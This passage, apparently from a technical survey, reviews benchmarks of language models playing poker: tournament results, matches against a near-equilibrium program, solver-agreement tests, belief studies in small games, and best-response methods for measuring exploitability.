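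The data do not show that winning hands leads to losing money, though some newspapers turned the link into that claim. The poker player Andy Bloch, commenting on the blog, also objected to Siler's explanation that players give too much weight to frequent small wins. A player who enters hands that a better player would fold wins some of them, and so wins more hands overall, but loses money on the bad ones. Another reader, Patrick Koch, added that such a player could lose money even if winning and losing pots were the same size, by losing more pots than they won.

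This is a good objection. At a six-player table, a player who folds nearly everything pays 1.5 big blinds every six hands, or 25 bb/100, so waiting is fairly cheap. Players who win a high share of hands are often just playing too many. Siler's correlation fits either explanation, and telling them apart would require knowing the sizes of the pots each player won and lost.

Waiting for good hands costs three times as much heads-up as at a six-player table, because each player pays the same 1.5 big blinds every two hands instead of every six. A heads-up player therefore has to contest many more pots, and winning more of them is less likely to be a bad sign. In reply to Bloch, Siler wrote that the negative relationship between pots won and money won might disappear or even reverse heads-up. The Game Arena results fit this in one respect, since Gemini 3 Pro, the tightest of the ten models, lost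 money with a style that would cost far less at a full table.

### Smaller tournaments

The clearest gap between hands won and money won comes from a much smaller heads-up tournament. In *LLM Poker Arena*, Ohanian (2026) had six models play each other for 1,000 hands per pairing, or 5,000 hands per model. Chips carried over between hands, and a model that went broke bought a new stack.

| Model | Hands won | Return (bb/100) | New stacks bought |
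|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | +143 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.9% | +90 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.6% | +87 | 43 |
| Grok 4.1 | 61.2% | +40 | 46 |
| Mistral Large | 35.7% | −42 | 54 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 63.9% | −318 | 164 |

DeepSeek won the most hands but lost the most money. It went broke about once every 30 hands. If its average win was $W$ big blinds, the formula for return gives an average loss of roughly $1.77W+8.8$. For example, if its average win was 5 big blinds, its average loss was nearly 18. Ohanian says this happened because DeepSeek would not fold when it was behind. The fold rates are consistent with that, since DeepSeek folded to only 31% of raises, the lowest share of the six models.

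Winning more hands does not predict losing money here either. Mistral won the fewest hands and also lost money, while Grok won almost as many as DeepSeek and made a profit.

Game Arena's margins of error run from about 4 to 12 bb/100 after 180,000 hands. With 5,000 hands, a sample 36 times smaller, they would be six times wider, or about 24 to 72 bb/100, and wider still without mirrored deals. DeepSeek's loss is well outside that range, but the order of the top three models could easily be luck. Ohanian also calls for larger samples and notes that professionals usually want 50,000 to 100,000 hands.

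The records are also inconsistent. Ohanian lists DeepSeek's average winning pot as 706 chips and its average investment in those pots as 156. The winner of a heads-up hand must have put in at least half the pot, so the average investment should be at least 353. "Investment" may leave out some of the bets. A more serious possibility is that the software overpaid players who were all-in for a small amount, which would make the returns wrong as well.

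GPT-5.2 led both this tournament and Game Arena, but it seems to have played very differently in each. It raised before the flop in only 35% of hands in Ohanian's tournament, while in Game Arena it opened 92% of its small blinds and re-raised 35% of the time from the big blind. The set-up around a model apparently affects how it plays, so a label such as "loose-passive" may describe the combination of model and prompt.

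In a third experiment, *Watch LLMs play 21,000 hands of Poker* (January 2026), jazarwil ran 163 games with several models at each table. A reader asked why GPT-5.2 had a higher win rate than Gemini 3 Flash but lost money while Gemini made a profit. jazarwil suggested that Gemini won larger pots on average and played more hands because it went broke less often. The second reason applies only when chips carry over and broke players drop out. Another reader thought the results looked like a random walk. That may be true, and jazarwil could not afford to run many more games, at about $30 each for tables with the larger models.

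PokerBattle, held in 2025, seated nine models at four cash tables for five days. *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* reports that each model started with $100,000, the big blind was $20, and the software topped up stacks to 100 big blinds. *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists the winners' profits over 3,799 hands as 48 bb/100 for o3, 44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 38 for Grok. Game Arena's margins of error, scaled to this many hands, would be at least 28 bb/100. The formats differ, so this is a rough guide, but gaps of 4 and 6 bb/100 are too small to rank the three models on such a sample.

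The three winners together made $99,128, nearly the $100,000 that Llama 4 lost. Llama entered more than 60% of hands at a nine-player table, and van der Hoeven reports that the other models deliberately sought hands against it. PokerBattle's ranking may therefore mainly show which models won the most from one very weak opponent. The poker player Victoria Livschitz, who analysed the hands, also considered 3,800 too few for firm conclusions about skill, but enough to see how the models played.

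Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) aims to find which model can make the most money, but it rates 17 models by their finishing order in 100-hand games at ten-player tables, based on chip counts and order of elimination. A model that finishes second gets the same credit whether it doubled its chips or barely broke even. GPT-5.2 came first with a loose style, and Gemini 3 Flash came third playing much tighter and less aggressively. A model's final chip count varied widely when the cards changed, even if the seats stayed the same.

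### Scoring skills separately

In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) tried to measure poker skill without relying on results alone. They gave each of seven models nine scores from 0 to 1, then averaged them. Some scores are based on the model's recorded actions, such as how far its bets are from published equilibrium-style references (bet sizing) and how steady its play stays after an unlucky loss (composure). Others are based on what the model writes, such as whether it identifies its own hand correctly. Other language models judge part of the scores for bluffing and reading opponents.

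The models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands, seven to a table, and each model started every tournament with $1,000. The standard errors below are calculated from the spread between tournaments.

| Model | Hands won | Tournaments won | Chips won | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.4% | 14 | +15,730 | 5,100 |
| Grok 4 | 19.0% | 8 | +3,705 | 3,200 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.6% | 5 | −937 | 2,800 |
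| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 9 | −1,060 | 3,600 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.7% | 4 | −2,095 | 2,700 |
| Qwen3-max | 13.0% | 7 | −2,785 | 2,800 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.3% | 3 | −12,558 | 3,000 |

GPT-5.4 won more tournaments than Grok 4 but still lost money, although luck could easily explain its loss. Only Claude's profit and Kimi's loss clearly differ from zero. The blinds add to the noise because they rise from $5/$10 to $50/$100 over the 20 hands. By the last five hands, a starting stack is worth only 10 big blinds, and each big blind won is worth ten times as much money as at the start.

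Claude won the most chips but came fifth on the average of the nine scores, at 0.575. Grok 4 came first with 0.614. Singla and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard misranks the models and hides strengths that separate scores reveal. The separate scores are useful for diagnosis. For example, DeepSeek had the best bet sizing and Gemini made the fewest factual mistakes about its cards and odds, but neither made money.

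The conclusion about misranking is harder to accept. The average scores of first and fifth place differ by less than 0.04, and the average weights all nine skills equally, although nobody knows how much each one is worth in chips. One of the scores rewards varied actions, which could favour a model that varies its play at the wrong moments. The rank correlation between average score and chips was 0.57, too weak to distinguish from chance with seven models. Despite its faults, win rate (the share of hands won) correlated more strongly with chips in the same tournament, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

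Singla and colleagues also tested whether notes from earlier tournaments help. In ten paired tournaments per model, the notes raised GPT-5.4's result by an average of 115 chips and lowered Kimi's by 109, but neither change was statistically significant. If the difference between the models is real, showing models their earlier hands, as Game Arena does, helps some more than others, and a benchmark without memory could rank the same models differently.

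## Comparing language models with equilibrium play

In the tournaments between language models, each model's return depended on which other models took part. Comparing every model with equilibrium play removes this dependence. Some researchers have models play full matches against a near-equilibrium program. Others give a model individual decisions and count how often its choices match those of a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies.

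### Matches against GTO Wizard AI

Provost and colleagues published a benchmark in March 2026 in which 14 language models each played 5,000 heads-up hands against GTO Wizard AI. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds, twice as many as in Game Arena. The prompt stated that the opponent approximates a Nash equilibrium.

The main evidence of the opponent's strength is that it beat Slumbot in a 150,000-hand match in 2022. Provost and colleagues also describe the opponent's exploitability as close to zero, but they give no measurement, and a win over one opponent can't establish that exploitability is low.

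| Player | Return (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| *Program that always folds* | −64.6 | 1.7 |
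| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 |
| *Program that always goes all-in* | −380.6 | 2.2 |

Every model lost after its returns were corrected for luck using AIVAT, which a later section explains. In actual chips, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished ahead by 29 and 21 bb/100.

The program that always folds is a useful baseline. It loses half a big blind from the small blind and a whole one from the big blind, so it would lose 75 bb/100 against an opponent that always raised. It actually lost 64.6 bb/100 because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds its small blind. GPT-4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano would all have lost less by folding every hand. Grok 4 did about as well as folding, and GPT-5.3 lost a quarter as much as the folding program. OpenAI's best result improved by 120 bb/100 in the two years and nine months between GPT-4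 and GPT-5.3.

Three of these models also played in Game Arena, where the order was very different:

| Model | Return against GTO Wizard AI | Return in Game Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | −15.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | +27.1 |

Grok 4 made the most money of the three against other language models but lost the most to GTO Wizard AI. Luck probably doesn't explain this, because the gap between Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro is about 3.5 standard errors in the first column and even larger in the second. The comparison is imperfect because the set-ups differ in stack size and only Game Arena shows models their earlier hands. But Grok 4's style may well explain the reversal. In Game Arena it re-raised 57% of the raises it faced, which can win a lot from opponents who respond badly but lose a lot to one who responds well.

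### Which mistakes a fixed opponent can detect

Each model receives only the current hand, so its strategy stays fixed during the match and its loss is a lower bound on its exploitability. For GPT-5.3, that bound is about 16 bb/100, ignoring sampling error.

The all-in program shows how loose such a bound can be. GTO Wizard AI won 381 bb/100 from it. An opponent who knew that the program goes all-in with any two cards could call with the better half of all hands. Those hands beat a random hand about 58% of the time, so each call would earn about 32 big blinds on average. The opponent would win more than 1,500 bb/100, around four times as much as GTO Wizard AI.

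GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it misses this money and profits from value mistakes but not frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues found a likely frequency mistake in GPT-5.3's play from the big blind. When GPT-5.3 faces a raise, it re-raises with only its best hands and calls with almost all the others. An observant opponent could fold most hands to these re-raises, so GPT-5.3 would earn little with its best cards. But GTO Wizard AI keeps responding as if some of the re-raises were bluffs.

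Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are probably highly exploitable, partly because they choose actions almost deterministically. In hold'em, determinism alone is weak evidence of exploitability. Kuhn poker has only three cards, so a player has to randomise with individual cards to be unpredictable. Hold'em has 1,326 possible starting hands, so a player could always bluff with some weak hands, never bluff with others, and still be unpredictable. GPT-5.3's one-sided re-raising is better evidence, but the benchmark can't show how much the model would lose because of it.

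Some value mistakes are easy to see in the models' explanations. GPT-5.3 misread the suits of its own cards in about 2% of hands. GPT-4 once looked at a board with three fives and decided that it contained five of them. Li and colleagues quote a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it held a king and a queen with no pair. It actually had a full house, with three fours and two threes. (Li and colleagues describe it as three fours, so people misread poker hands too.)

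Misread cards probably account for only a small part of GPT-5.3's loss. It lost an average of 0.16 big blinds per hand, so if the whole loss came from the 2% of hands in which it misread cards, it would have to lose an average of 8 big blinds on each of them. In most of these hands, it only confused two cards of the same suit with two of different suits, a mistake that usually loses much less than that.

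### Adding expert rules

Li and colleagues designed PokerSkill (May 2026), a program that gives a language model expert advice, to reduce such mistakes without training a model or using a solver during play. It first converts the situation into labels, including the type of hand the model holds (one of 23), the kind of shared cards on the table, and which of about 60 betting patterns has occurred. The labels determine which passages of advice the model sees. Before the flop, for example, the advice includes how often equilibrium play uses each action with each hand.

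PokerSkill also gives each hand a budget for betting and another for calling. With a pair that uses the highest shared card, the model can usually bet in two rounds and call in all three rounds after the flop. With a weaker pair, it can call only once or twice. Large bets use more of the budget. When a budget runs out, the program removes that option, and the model chooses from the rest.

The table gives returns against GTO Wizard AI in bb/100, with standard errors.

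| Player | Simple prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Rules only, no language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

Without a language model, PokerSkill takes the first action on its list of acceptable ones. This did as well as GPT-5.5 with a simple prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that rules and models work better together than apart. The GPT-5.5 results are good evidence for this, but the results for the two Claude models are too uncertain to show that they improved on the rules alone.

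Li and colleagues also point out that all three combinations lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did, though they acknowledge that this comparison is indirect. Slumbot played its match in 2022, and GTO Wizard AI may have changed since then. The benchmark's leaderboard has a column for the program's version.

PokerSkill's rules are public, and without a language model it always does the same thing in the same situation. An opponent who studied the code might beat it by far more than 13 bb/100. A match against GTO Wizard AI can't show whether an opponent could do this, or whether adding GPT-5.5 makes the program harder to exploit.

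GPT-5.5's return of −13.2 is the best that either team reports for a language model with a simple prompt. As of June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* stated that every major language model had played and none had won.

### Scoring single decisions

Matches are slow and expensive. Playing GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands took 636 hours and cost $1,915. *POKERBENCH* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a faster test with 11,000 separate decisions from six-player no-limit hold'em, 1,000 before the flop and 10,000 after it.

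They sampled flops evenly from 11 types, such as flops with one high card and few possible straights or flushes. They used solver strategies to find the best action for different private cards. They kept only hands where the solver chose one action more than half the time, and made that action the correct answer. The correct answers are split equally among folding, checking, calling, and betting or raising. Without this balance, a model could score almost 90% by always folding.

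Zhuang and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose the correct action 66% of the time. They also trained a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B, on similar decisions, and it chose correctly 81% of the time.

Three versions of this Llama model, taken from different stages of training, had accuracy scores of 61%, 70% and 81%. Each pair played 50,000 heads-up hands, and the more accurate version won every match, by between 25 and 51 bb/100. This is good evidence that return rises with accuracy as one model learns. But all three versions learned from the same data, so they probably had similar weaknesses.

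Against GPT-4, however, the best Llama version lost by 22 bb/100 over 1,000 hands, despite being 15 percentage points more accurate. A sample this small can't establish which model is better. Even with mirrored deals, the margin of error in *SpinGPT* would grow to about ±23 bb/100 over 1,000 hands.

The results by stage of the hand are more informative than the total. About three-quarters of the hands ended before the flop, and Llama gained 18 bb/100 in these. It lost 59 bb/100 in hands that ended on the flop or turn and gained 18 bb/100 in those that reached the river. So Llama did well in the smallest pots and badly in many of the larger ones. A model with this pattern could win most hands and still lose money, though Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many hands each model won.

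The researchers blame Llama's losses partly on "donk bets", in which a player bets into the opponent who raised before the flop. Solvers rarely make these bets, so Llama saw few examples in training. GPT-4 made them in 15 of 60 opportunities and won all 15 hands. Llama was also passive after the flop and folded too often, which suited GPT-4's aggressive style. A test that contains only situations from near-equilibrium play can't measure how well a model handles opponents who play differently.

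### What agreement with a solver leaves out

PokerBench counts every wrong action equally, although some mistakes cost far more than others. In the six-player hand with two jacks, for example, a bad call would have cost more than a hundred times as much as a missed chance to steal the blinds. An agent that only rarely made the expensive mistake could score very well on accuracy and still lose money. Sattiraju notes in *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players* that PokerBench publishes the correct action for each decision but not the expected value of the alternatives. Weighting the mistakes by cost would require solving the situations again.

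Agreement with a solver also doesn't measure whether a model chooses each action at the right frequency. If equilibrium play raises 60% of the time and calls 40%, a model that always raises gets a perfect score and one that calls gets zero, even though both actions have the same expected value against equilibrium play.

A Kuhn poker player can score perfectly on agreement with the most frequent equilibrium action and still choose actions with the wrong frequencies. Suppose the equilibrium player from the earlier example always chose its most frequent action. It would never bet a jack, because equilibrium play checks the jack two times in three, and it would always fold a queen to a bet. It would still break even against equilibrium play, because it would make only frequency mistakes.

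A best response can still beat this player. From either seat, the opponent bets the jack, winning 1 ante when the player folds the queen and losing 2 when the player calls with the king. With the queen, the opponent checks and breaks even. With the king, the opponent wins 1 ante against each of the other two cards. The opponent's net gain is 1 ante over the six possible deals, so the player's exploitability is 1/6 of an ante per hand. The player would score perfectly on a test like PokerBench and break even against a perfect version of GTO Wizard AI, so neither test would reveal the weakness.

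This example also contradicts a claim by Zhuang and colleagues that equilibrium play is enough to beat any imperfect strategy.

A single accuracy score can also hide large differences between types of decision. Sattiraju tested seven newer models on PokerBench. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest accuracy, 27%, hardly better than giving the same answer every time. Because it called almost indiscriminately, it was the most accurate model when calling was correct and the least accurate on every other type of decision.

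GPT-5 mini was the most accurate model in Sattiraju's PokerBench test, at 60%, but it lost 95 bb/100 in Game Arena, by far the worst result there. Sattiraju didn't test any of the other Game Arena models, so they might have scored even lower on PokerBench. But doing best on PokerBench clearly doesn't guarantee a good return.

### Beliefs and actions in five small games

In games small enough to solve, researchers can calculate the value of each action and what a player should believe about the opponent's cards. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, November 2026) does this for Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Mistral-Nemo, three small language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. It covers Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, Goofspiel (a bidding game) and Dark Hex (a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces).

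Each model played against four opponents. One always bets, one learned by playing itself, one uses an equilibrium strategy from CFR+, and one responds to its estimate of what the model holds. At every decision, the researchers asked the model for an action. In a separate request, they asked it to estimate the probability of each possible hidden state.

They compared these stated beliefs with the equilibrium posterior, which is the correct set of probabilities if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. Suppose a player in Kuhn poker checks a queen and the opponent bets. The equilibrium opponent in the earlier example bets every king and one jack in three, so the chance that it has the king is 75%. If a model assigns the king a probability of 50%, matching the posterior would mean moving 0.25 probability from the jack to the king, so the model's error is 0.25.

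| Stated belief | Average error |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 |
| OLMo | 0.283 |
| Mistral | 0.288 |
| Equal probability for every state | 0.34–0.35 |
| Correct at the first decision, then never updated | 0.17–0.18 |

The models did better than a player who always gives every possibility the same probability, but worse than one who starts each hand with the correct probabilities and then ignores the opponent's actions.

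However, the equilibrium posterior isn't always the right belief. In the Kuhn example, a bet from the opponent who always bets reveals nothing about its card, so the correct belief would be 50%. A model that had worked this out would still have an error of 0.25. When Kingston and colleagues gave the models information about earlier hands, all three moved further from the equilibrium posterior. The longer prompt may have confused them, or they may have learned something about their opponents.

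The models often took the same action regardless of the state of the game. In 38 of the 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, the CFR+ strategy's preferred action varied and the test could detect whether the model's action did too. In 10 of these 38, the model always took the same action when it had the same options. OLMo did this against all four opponents in Kuhn poker, so its card did not affect how it played.

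These results come from temperature 0, at which a model always gives its most likely answer. At temperature 0.2, which adds a little randomness, the number of combinations with completely constant actions fell from 16 to 5, including those where the CFR+ strategy didn't vary either. OLMo's play in Kuhn poker was no longer constant at all. This doesn't prove that OLMo's actions had started to depend on its cards, because the measure requires every action in a group of similar decisions to be the same, and a few random choices could be enough to change the result.

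Unlike PokerBench, this study also measures the value of each action. Across the three models, 80% of actions in Kuhn poker and 87% in Leduc were within 0.01 payoff units of the best action, assuming equilibrium play afterwards. In the other three games, the share was between 51% and 65%. Many departures from the CFR+ strategy therefore reduced the payoff against equilibrium play only slightly or not at all.

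A high share of near-best actions doesn't necessarily mean that a model plays well. OLMo's actions in Kuhn poker didn't depend on its card, yet 83% of them were near-best, compared with 78% for Qwen, whose actions did vary with the state. In several Kuhn situations, equilibrium play mixes two actions that are worth the same, so either choice counts as near-best. The share also doesn't measure how much the remaining mistakes reduce the model's expected return.

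Finally, Kingston and colleagues checked whether each action was a best response to the model's own stated belief. Where actions varied with the state at most decisions, Qwen chose a best response 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral 17 points more often, and OLMo 4 points less often. The prompts may partly explain the low agreement, because the prompt for a belief describes an opponent that nobody can exploit, while the one for an action doesn't describe the opponent at all.

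### Stated reasoning and action

*HOW FAR ARE LLMs FROM PROFESSIONAL POKER PLAYERS?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar inconsistency in the explanations models write when choosing an action. In one limit hold'em hand, Qwen2.5-3B correctly describes a ten and a three as weak, writes that folding is best, and then raises. The researchers call this a "knowing–doing gap".

To measure it, they had GPT-4.1-mini rate 20 explanations from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. For Leduc poker, the ratings were:

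| Model | Action matches reasoning | Facts are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.53 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.68 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.78 | 1.23 |
| o4-mini | 1.85 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.87 | 1.73 |

The gap exists but is small in the larger models. All five models followed their own reasoning more reliably than they got the facts right, so factual errors seem to be the bigger problem. These ratings are rough because each rests on only 20 explanations, and GPT-4.1-mini rated its own explanations as well as the other models'.

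The models also played 100 hands against each of several traditional programs. In Leduc poker, all eight models lost to CFR+. Some beat weaker programs, and GPT-4.1-mini won 42 chips from one program trained by reinforcement learning and 61 from another. A hundred hands is a very small sample, but the results fit the pattern in Grok 4's results, where a model wins chips from flawed opponents and loses to a near-equilibrium one.

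A language model can explain its play better than another model and still play worse. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate professional reasoning and then rewarded it for actions that a CFR solver favoured. Its rating for using game theory instead of rules of thumb rose from 0.95 to 1.93, above o4-mini's 1.80. Its loss to CFR+ in Leduc also fell, from 68.5 to 34 chips, but o4-mini lost only 8.

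They then built ToolPoker, which lets the same small model query a solver for actions. Its loss to CFR+ fell to 3 chips. In limit hold'em, its loss to a neural-network version of CFR fell from 101 chips to 5. These results show that the model can use a solver reliably, but reveal little about how well it understands poker. PokerSkill's results are better evidence of the model's judgement because no solver chooses the action, though they still depend heavily on the expert rules.

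### Which tests could expose myopic play

A match against GTO Wizard AI can expose myopic play that loses money within a hand. The all-in program is an extreme case, since it presumably wins most of its hands but has the worst return in the table. When an agent's weakness is less obvious, a poor return could also come from misreading cards or folding too much. An evaluator would need the share of hands won and the return by pot size to distinguish these causes, but the benchmark doesn't report either figure.

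The same match can't show whether the model neglects how its play in one hand affects later hands, because GTO Wizard AI never learns and the model starts every hand afresh.

In its present form, PokerBench can't separate myopic play from other errors. It doesn't measure win rate, and it counts a disastrous call in a huge pot the same as a missed steal. Ratings of whether actions match reasoning can't detect myopic play either, since a model that clearly explains a short-sighted plan and then carries it out would get full marks. The explanations can provide clues. At the six-player table, for example, one model's stated reason for raising with a seven and a two was that it might win the blinds. But the stated reason may not be the real cause of the action.

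The method in *Instrumenting Failure* comes closest. It accounts for later play when valuing an action, so an action that looks good now but loses more later counts as a mistake. The stated belief can also help show whether the model misjudged the opponent's cards or judged them correctly and still chose badly. But none of the five games lets a player risk a large stack to win a small pot.

A more direct test would use situations where the action most likely to win the pot isn't the one with the highest expected return. For example, a player holding the queen in the first seat of Kuhn poker wins more pots against the equilibrium player by betting than by checking, but loses more money. A model that consistently bet in situations like this would be prioritizing winning pots over making money. None of these studies reports such a test, but a solver could find suitable situations in no-limit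 hold'em.

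## Searching for an opponent that beats the agent

One Kuhn player in the previous section agreed with a solver on every decision and broke even against equilibrium play, yet the right opponent could win a sixth of an ante per hand from it. To find weaknesses like this, an evaluator has to look for the opponent that does best against that particular agent. A computer can calculate this opponent exactly in a small game, but in hold'em it can only search for a good one, and even that takes a lot of computation when the agent is a language model.

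### Calculating a best response exactly

A Kuhn poker agent might play the equilibrium strategy except that it bluffs too often, betting half of its jacks instead of a third when it is in the second seat and its opponent checks. To find the best response from the first seat, the evaluator starts by fixing the agent's strategy, so the agent's choices become random events with known probabilities, like the deal.

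The next step is to weight each hidden card by the probability that the agent holds it and plays as it did. Suppose the opponent has the queen and checks, and the agent bets. Before the bet, the agent was equally likely to have the jack or the king. It bets half the time with the jack and always with the king, so the weights are ½ × ½ = ¼ for the jack and ½ × 1 = ½ for the king, making the king twice as likely as the jack.

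The last step is to choose the opponent's best action at each decision, starting from the end of the hand. Calling with the queen wins 2 antes a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, an average loss of 2/3. Folding loses 1, so calling is better. For the first action, if the opponent checks the queen, the agent bets three times in four, and the opponent calls and loses an average of 2/3. The rest of the time the agent checks a jack and the opponent wins 1. Checking therefore loses an average of 1/4 of an ante. Betting would win 1 from the jack and lose 2 to the king, an average loss of 1/2, so checking is better.

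The same steps for the other two cards give the whole best response:

| Card | Best plan | Average result against this agent | Average result against equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Check, fold to a bet | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Check, call a bet | −1/4 | −1/3 |
| King | Check, call a bet | +5/4 | +7/6 |
| All cards | | 0 | −1/18 |

The agent plays an equilibrium strategy in its other seat, so a best response earns only the usual 1/18 there. The agent's exploitability is the average of 0 and 1/18, or 1/36 of an ante per hand.

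The best response has to make the same choice with the queen whether the agent has the jack or the king. If a faulty program let the best response depend on the agent's card, it would call against the jack and fold against the king, and the program would report a profit of 1/4 with the queen instead of a loss of 1/4. A similar error can occur in games with simultaneous moves if one player's choice depends on the other's. *NashDreamer* (2026) avoids this by having one player move first and hiding that move from the other.

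A trained neural network doesn't come with a table of probabilities, so *NashDreamer* and *NashPG* (2025) both build one by querying the network in every situation a player can distinguish (an "information set"). They then run the backward calculation on that table. The time and memory this takes grow in proportion to the number of information sets, according to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025). Leduc poker has 936 of them, as *StratFormer* (2026) notes. Once the table is built, finding the best response takes about 30 microseconds, according to *Approximate exploitability*.

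### Local best response

Hold'em has far too many situations for such a table. Lisý and Bowling therefore designed local best response, which plays ordinary hands against the agent and looks only one action ahead. It needs access to the agent's strategy and works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, give equal probability to every pair of private cards the agent could have. These probabilities are the agent's "range".
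2. After each of the agent's actions, multiply the probability of each pair by how often the agent takes that action with it. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.
3. When it is the search program's turn, estimate the value of calling and of several bet sizes. Assume that the agent may fold to a bet straight away, but that otherwise both players check or call until the showdown.
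4. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if no value is above zero.

Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the cost of calling and $w$ the chance of winning a showdown against the agent's range. For a raise of $a$, let $f$ be the chance that the agent folds and $w'$ the chance of beating the hands that don't fold. Then

$$\text{call}=wP-(1-w)c,\qquad \text{raise}=fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\big].$$

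In the sample hand at the start, GPT-5 mini held two tens when Sonnet bet 10 chips on the river, making the pot 30. Suppose the search program held those tens instead, and that Sonnet's range before the bet was 30% queens, which it bets 80% of the time; 20% missed straights, which it bets 60% of the time; and 50% weaker pairs, which it never bets. After the bet, the weights are 0.24 for queens and 0.12 for missed straights, so the tens win one time in three. Calling is worth ⅓ × 30 − ⅔ × 10, or about 3.3 chips.

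The program also evaluates raising by 30. If Sonnet folds every missed straight and half of its queens, the raise succeeds two times in three and is worth ⅔ × 30 − ⅓ × 40, or about 6.7 chips, so the program would bluff with its tens. If Sonnet still folded every missed straight but only a quarter of its queens, the raise would lose 5 chips on average and the program would call.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the annual computer poker competitions, with 200 big blinds per player. They also tested a fifth program that treated every hand separately instead of grouping similar ones. Its strategy covered only a few bet sizes, and it played with 100 big blinds. The table gives the search program's winnings in mbb/hand. In the first two columns, the search program only checked or called before the turn.

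| Program | Pot-sized bets and all-ins, from the turn | 56 bet sizes, from the turn | 56 bet sizes, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 5,062 | 619 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 574 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 2,429 |
| Program without card grouping | −536 | 2,403 | 1,607 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand. Each of the four competition programs lost more than four times that much in its worst result in the table, even though Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition. Slumbot beat Act1 in that competition but lost more to the search program. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to the way the programs grouped similar hands together, which the search program never has to do.

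### A failed search doesn't mean a safe agent

The search program's winnings, like any opponent's, are only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, and they can be far below it. Three of the competition programs lost less than 800 mbb/hand when the search could bet from the start, but several thousand when it had to wait before betting. Having more options made the search worse because it is greedy. It bets big before it has much information about the agent's cards, or makes the agent fold when the pot could have grown.

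Against a player who always calls, the best response waits until all the cards are out and goes all-in with the better hand, winning about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response goes all-in as soon as it is slightly ahead and wins only 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the turn, it won 49.

The search lost 536 mbb/hand to the program without card grouping when both sides used only the bet sizes the program knew, even though an exact calculation put the program's exploitability in that restricted game at 90 mbb/hand. With unfamiliar bet sizes, the search won 2,403 mbb/hand, because the program treated each one as the nearest size it knew. An evaluator who ran only the first test could have concluded that the program was almost impossible to beat.

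Local best response also loses to newer programs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *OpenHoldem*, report that it lost 336 mbb/hand to their neural network. They take this as evidence of low exploitability, though they acknowledge that it doesn't prove the network flawless. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games*, trained a program that played evenly with a recent version of Slumbot over 900,000 hands. Local best response scored −1,623 against the trained program.

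These negative scores are weak evidence of low exploitability. Every agent's exploitability is at least zero, and a search that loses money doesn't raise that lower bound. The programs may well be harder to exploit than their predecessors, but a loss of 1,623 mbb/hand can't show by how much.

### Training an opponent

Another approach is to train an opponent by reinforcement learning. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, the agent is part of the environment, and the opponent can learn by trial and error to win as much as possible. Li, Xu and colleagues describe this method too, although they tested their own network with local best response.

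In *Approximate exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues developed an opponent that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the hand. At each decision, the opponent repeatedly samples the agent's hidden cards, using probabilities based on the agent's earlier actions, and plays out what might follow. The network learns to estimate how good each position is, so unlike local best response, the method needs no hand-written assumption about the rest of the hand.

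They checked it in two games small enough for exact calculation, using one agent that played at random and another trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table shows their results converted to exploitability per game.

| Game | Agent | Exact exploitability | Found by the trained opponent | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 2.37 | 2.04 | 86% |
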